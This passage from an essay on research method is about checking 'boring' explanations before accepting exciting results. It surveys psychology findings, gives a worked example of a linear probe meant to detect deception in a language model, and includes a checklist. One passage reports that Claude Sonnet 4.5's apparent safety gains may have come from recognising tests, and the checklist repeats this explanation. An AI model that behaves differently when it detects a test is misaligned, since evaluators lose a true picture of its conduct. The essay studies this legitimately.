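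So an alternative that people find silly does little to weaken their belief in the first idea. A researcher who adds "it could be a bug" to her list without finding it at all plausible may benefit as little as the people who explained a Marlins win. This is a problem because a true explanation can look silly at first. Few people in 1904 would have found it plausible that a horse was answering fraction problems by watching for tiny movements of the questioner's head.

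The study also gives some evidence that considering one good alternative leads people to consider others. Fans who had explained only an Expos win predicted that the Philadelphia Phillies would finish about third, while fans who had also explained a win by the Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs predicted about second. The researchers hadn't asked these fans to explain a Phillies win, and the Phillies did win the division. However, fans who had explained nothing predicted a finish between these two, so the second explanation may only have undone the effect of the first.

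### Why a short list may be better

Asking people for too many alternatives can increase their bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), which studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. Participants who listed two ways an event might have gone differently showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten showed more than usual. Sanna and colleagues think this happened because coming up with ten was hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives.

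*Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports a similar result for people who listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. *Belief perseverance the role of accessible content and accessibility experiences* (2010) extends the finding to beliefs that people keep after learning that the evidence for them was false. Participants who listed many reasons for a different outcome held on to the false one more strongly than those who listed few.

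None of these people were testing a scientific hypothesis, and many social psychology findings have failed to replicate, so nobody should assume that two is the right number and ten is too many.

The suggestion is still easy to follow. A researcher can write down two or three rival hypotheses she could believe, and treat any difficulty in finding more as a sign of her own ignorance. Nanda's habit of giving most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet" serves the same purpose.

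Two other sources give general support for listing alternatives. In a review, Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that encouraging people to consider other causes can reduce hindsight bias, but warn that new tools for visualising data may increase it. In *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, Hirt, Kardes and Markman tested whether practice at generating alternatives on one topic also improves judgements about unrelated ones. They describe the method as useful when alternatives come easily.

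### Critics, training and side-by-side predictions

Another approach is to have someone else raise objections. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* describes experiments in which people played cards to discover a hidden rule, a task much like Wason's. Having a critic, or "kibitzer", more than doubled the rate at which players discovered rules. In one experiment everyone had a partner, so having a partner can't by itself explain the difference. The critics seem to have helped by playing more informative cards. Telling players to try to disprove their own ideas worked about as well, and combining the two methods was no better than using either alone.

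Training may help too. Sellier et al. (2019) had graduate students play a game in which they practised avoiding several biases and received personal feedback. The students later made better decisions in a business case, and their written answers suggested that their testing had been less one-sided. This is closer to research than predicting a baseball season, but the students were still working on a problem that someone else had set.

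Psychologists have got people to consider alternatives by showing them how likely the data would be under each of two hypotheses, or by asking a question that mentions both hypotheses instead of one. A researcher can do both by writing the rival explanations side by side, along with what each predicts.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal version of advice like Chamberlin's, called *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. An analyst using it makes a table with the hypotheses along the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

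The method has done poorly in trials. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested it on 24 people and found that it reduced confirmation bias only in those with no experience of intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, found that analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate than others from the same cohort who hadn't. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61%.

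One possible reason is that marking evidence as "consistent" ignores how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than another. In the earlier example, a language model's high exam score is consistent with a new ability, with leaked questions and with something else, but it is eight times as likely if the questions leaked as if something else explains it. The table also only sorts evidence the analyst already has. Intelligence analysts often can't get more, but a researcher can usually run another experiment. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against filling in tables than against using rival hypotheses to choose the next test.

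### Registered reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Much of this gap probably exists because journals and authors can no longer drop negative results. Some of it could exist because researchers may use registered reports to test ideas they doubt. Many of the registered reports were replications, for instance, but even among the others, only half had positive results.

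The format lets reviewers see the design while a control is still easy to add and before the researcher has an exciting result to defend. It doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the boring explanation. Von Osten could have registered his trials with the ear-muffs, followed the plan exactly and published a positive result.

### Language models as critics and as researchers

A language model can suggest rival explanations in seconds. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers. For papers in the *Nature* family of journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points matched a point made by a given reviewer, compared with 29% for two human reviewers. But reviewers miss boring explanations too, so agreement with them is a weak measure of success. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the study is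 weak evidence of what current models can do.

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. To avoid this, Nanda suggests presenting your own idea as someone else's claim and asking the model what that person missed.

AI systems that do research can make the same mistakes as people. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) had models work out which objects switched on a machine. The models did well when any one of several objects was enough but, like human adults, struggled when the machine needed two at once. The bias shrank when the models had to list possible rules and eliminate those that didn't fit. The models preferred a familiar kind of rule, as the chess players preferred the smothered mate. This doesn't show that they were drawn to exciting explanations.

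In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two automated research systems for problems such as leaked data and reporting only the best of several results. They found some, and were much better at detecting them when they had the logs and code as well as the finished paper. An automated researcher can at least keep a complete record of what it tried, which makes it easier for others to check for boring explanations.

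### What practitioners recommend

Researchers who supervise others have more specific advice, based on experience rather than trials. Nanda thinks just trying harder to be sceptical doesn't work well, which fits Lord and colleagues' results. He recommends regularly stopping to look for other hypotheses, and asking a colleague or a language model for more. When a researcher has two hypotheses, he suggests asking how likely the evidence was under each, rather than only whether the favourite predicted it.

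In his April 2026 post *my most common advice for junior researchers*, Lawrence Chan recommends quick sanity checks. Someone studying an AI agent could count how many of its attempts to use a tool succeeded, because the software connecting the agent to its tools is sometimes broken. Someone studying a reasoning model could check how long its reasoning is, because reasoning was accidentally switched off in a project Chan worked on. He also suggests reading typical examples and outliers. In one answer he read, Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi tedious and declined to write out the moves, though it clearly knew the method. A program that counted only correct answers would have recorded this as a failure to reason.

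Such checks should take minutes. Chan thinks a five-minute check has gone too far if it turns into three hours of building software. He also advises researchers to ask "why?" once more than they normally would. For example, if they think long written reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, they should ask why.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. The team admits to a bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. Its example of a simple method succeeding comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The exciting hypothesis that the model had become safe could explain the drop, but so could the boring one that it had become better at recognising tests.

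Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use. When they used this difference to steer the model away from treating its situation as a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This supports the boring explanation, but steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind notes that ruling them out is a central difficulty. Steering with random vectors of the same size would be a useful comparison.

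The team also recommends limiting open-ended exploration, usually to about two weeks, and then testing the idea with a prediction about what the model will do. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that such tests are needed because researchers can very easily fool themselves. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not very helpful while he is still exploring.

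All this advice is plausible, and some of it agrees with the laboratory results, but none of these writers tests it by comparing researchers who follow it with similar researchers who don't. Successful researchers may also misjudge which of their habits made them successful.

### A procedure, with an example

The following procedure combines the better-supported ideas:

1. Write down the result without explaining it.
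2. Write down the exciting explanation and a few boring ones that you could believe. Ask someone with no stake in the result for another.
3. Before running anything, write down what each explanation predicts for each possible test.
4. Run the cheapest test for which the predictions differ.
5. Reduce the claim to what the results support, then decide whether another test is worthwhile.

Suppose a language model plays a shop assistant in 1,000 conversations, half of which include instructions to mislead the customer. A researcher trains a linear probe on each of the network's 32 layers to tell deceptive answers from honest ones. She trains on 800 conversations and tests on the other 200, where the best probe is right 92% of the time. The exciting explanation for this result is that the network represents the fact that it is deceiving someone.

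She lists four boring explanations. Deceptive answers may use different words, or they may be longer. The labels may have leaked through traces of the instruction to mislead, which the probe can pick up. Finally, she chose the best of 32 layers, and one of them may have done well by luck.

Arithmetic is enough to test the last of these. If every probe were guessing, each would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 32 independent guessers would typically score about two standard deviations above average, or 57%. Luck in choosing the layer might have added a few points to the 92%, but it can't explain most of the gap between 50% and 92%.

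For the others, she considers three tests. One is a classifier that only counts the words in each answer. Another applies the same probing method to an untrained network. The third uses pairs of answers with identical wording, one honest and one deceptive, given under the same instructions.

| Explanation | Word counter | Untrained network | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network represents deception | No clear prediction | Well below 92% | Near 92% |
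| Different words | Near 92% | Well above 50% | Near 50% |
| Different length | Near 92% | Above 50% | Near 50% |
| Leaked instruction | No clear prediction | Well above 50% | Near 50% |

The word counter takes ten minutes and needs no new data, so she runs it first. It scores 90% on the 200 answers, only four fewer correct than the probe, and that gap could easily be chance. The result doesn't show whether wording or length explains the score, because the word counts add up to the length of the answer, but either would be a boring explanation.

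The untrained network takes an hour to run and scores 84%. The word counter scored 90% without any network, so the untrained network may have scrambled some of the information about the words. The remaining eight points therefore may not come from anything the network learned about deception in training.

Neither test shows that the exciting explanation is false, since a network could represent deception even if the words also reveal it. The matched pairs take more work but can distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher keeps the same shop, so an unfamiliar setting can't explain a fall in the score. She tells the assistant to make a sale no matter what and changes only the stock records. It says "Yes, we have that lamp" whether the records show forty lamps or none, so the same words are honest in one case and deceptive in the other. She then checks whether the original probe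 gives the deceptive answer in each pair the higher score.

It does so in 122 of 200 pairs, or 61%, where chance is 50%. The exciting explanation predicted about 92% and the boring ones about 50%, so neither was quite right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 68%, which makes pure guessing unlikely. A probe that detected a real difference in 22% of the pairs and guessed in the rest would also score 61% (22% + half of 78%).

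Another boring explanation could account for this remainder. In every pair, the deceptive answer is the one where the records show no lamps, so the probe might be responding to the empty stock. To test this, the researcher can reverse the pairs by telling the assistant to save the lamps for another customer. The assistant now says "No, we don't have that lamp" in both cases, and the deceptive answer is the one where the records show forty lamps. A probe that detects deception should still score about 61%, while one that detects empty stock should get most pairs backwards and score about 39%.

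Until she has run that test, she can claim the following:

- A linear probe separates deceptive from honest answers in this dataset with 92% accuracy, but counting words works about as well.
- When the wording and instructions are the same, the probe's accuracy falls to 61%. Something other than the wording of the answer therefore carries a weak signal, and its cause is unknown.

She can't claim that the probe is a lie detector or that the network represents deception. The network still might, since the original probe learned from data where words were an easy clue and may have missed a better signal. Training a new probe on some of the matched pairs and testing it on others would show whether the activations contain more information than the original probe used.

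### A list of boring explanations

Most of these explanations have come up in research on neural networks, and the quickest checks come first.

| Boring explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The prompt, a tool or a setting was wrong | Read some randomly chosen transcripts, and count failed tool calls |
| The model refused or ran out of space | Read the failures before counting them as inability |
| The scoring was wrong or too strict | Check a sample by hand, and give partial credit |
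| The wording or length gives the answer away | Try a classifier that only counts words, then match the wording |
| The instructions were ambiguous | State which instruction takes priority and run it again |
| The label leaked into the input | Remove the clue, and test on topics that weren't used in training |
| The researcher picked the best of many attempts | Fix every choice, then test on fresh data |
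| The model had seen the questions | Write new questions of similar difficulty |
| The pattern comes from the text, not from training | Run the same analysis on untrained networks |
| Any disturbance would have the same effect | Use random changes of the same size |
| The older method was badly tuned | Spend as much effort tuning it as the new one |
| A side effect of the training caused the gain | Replace the supposed cause with something inert |
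| The model recognised the test | Make the test more realistic, and see whether the behaviour changes |

A researcher can choose the two or three explanations that seem most plausible for her experiment and check whether her planned test could detect them. She doesn't need to run all thirteen tests on every result.

### When to stop

There is always another boring explanation, so a researcher needs a rule for stopping. One reasonable rule is to run a test only if

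chance that the boring explanation is right × cost of being wrong > cost of the test

Suppose a researcher plans to spend 60 working days building on a result from a probe, and would waste them all if a boring explanation were right. If she gives that explanation a 10% chance, the expected loss is six days, so a two-day test is worth running. If she gives it a 1% chance, the expected loss is only 0.6 days, so she should skip the test and mention the explanation when she publishes. She should also count the time other people would waste, and the harm from being wrong will be much greater if a company plans to use the probe to monitor its models. The calculation assumes the test would catch the problem, so an unreliable test is worth less.

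A researcher can only guess how likely a boring explanation is, and she will tend to guess low if she likes her result. She can ask a colleague with nothing to gain from the result to guess instead. If a test is worth running but she doesn't have the resources for it, she can still make a narrower claim that would hold even if the boring explanation were true.
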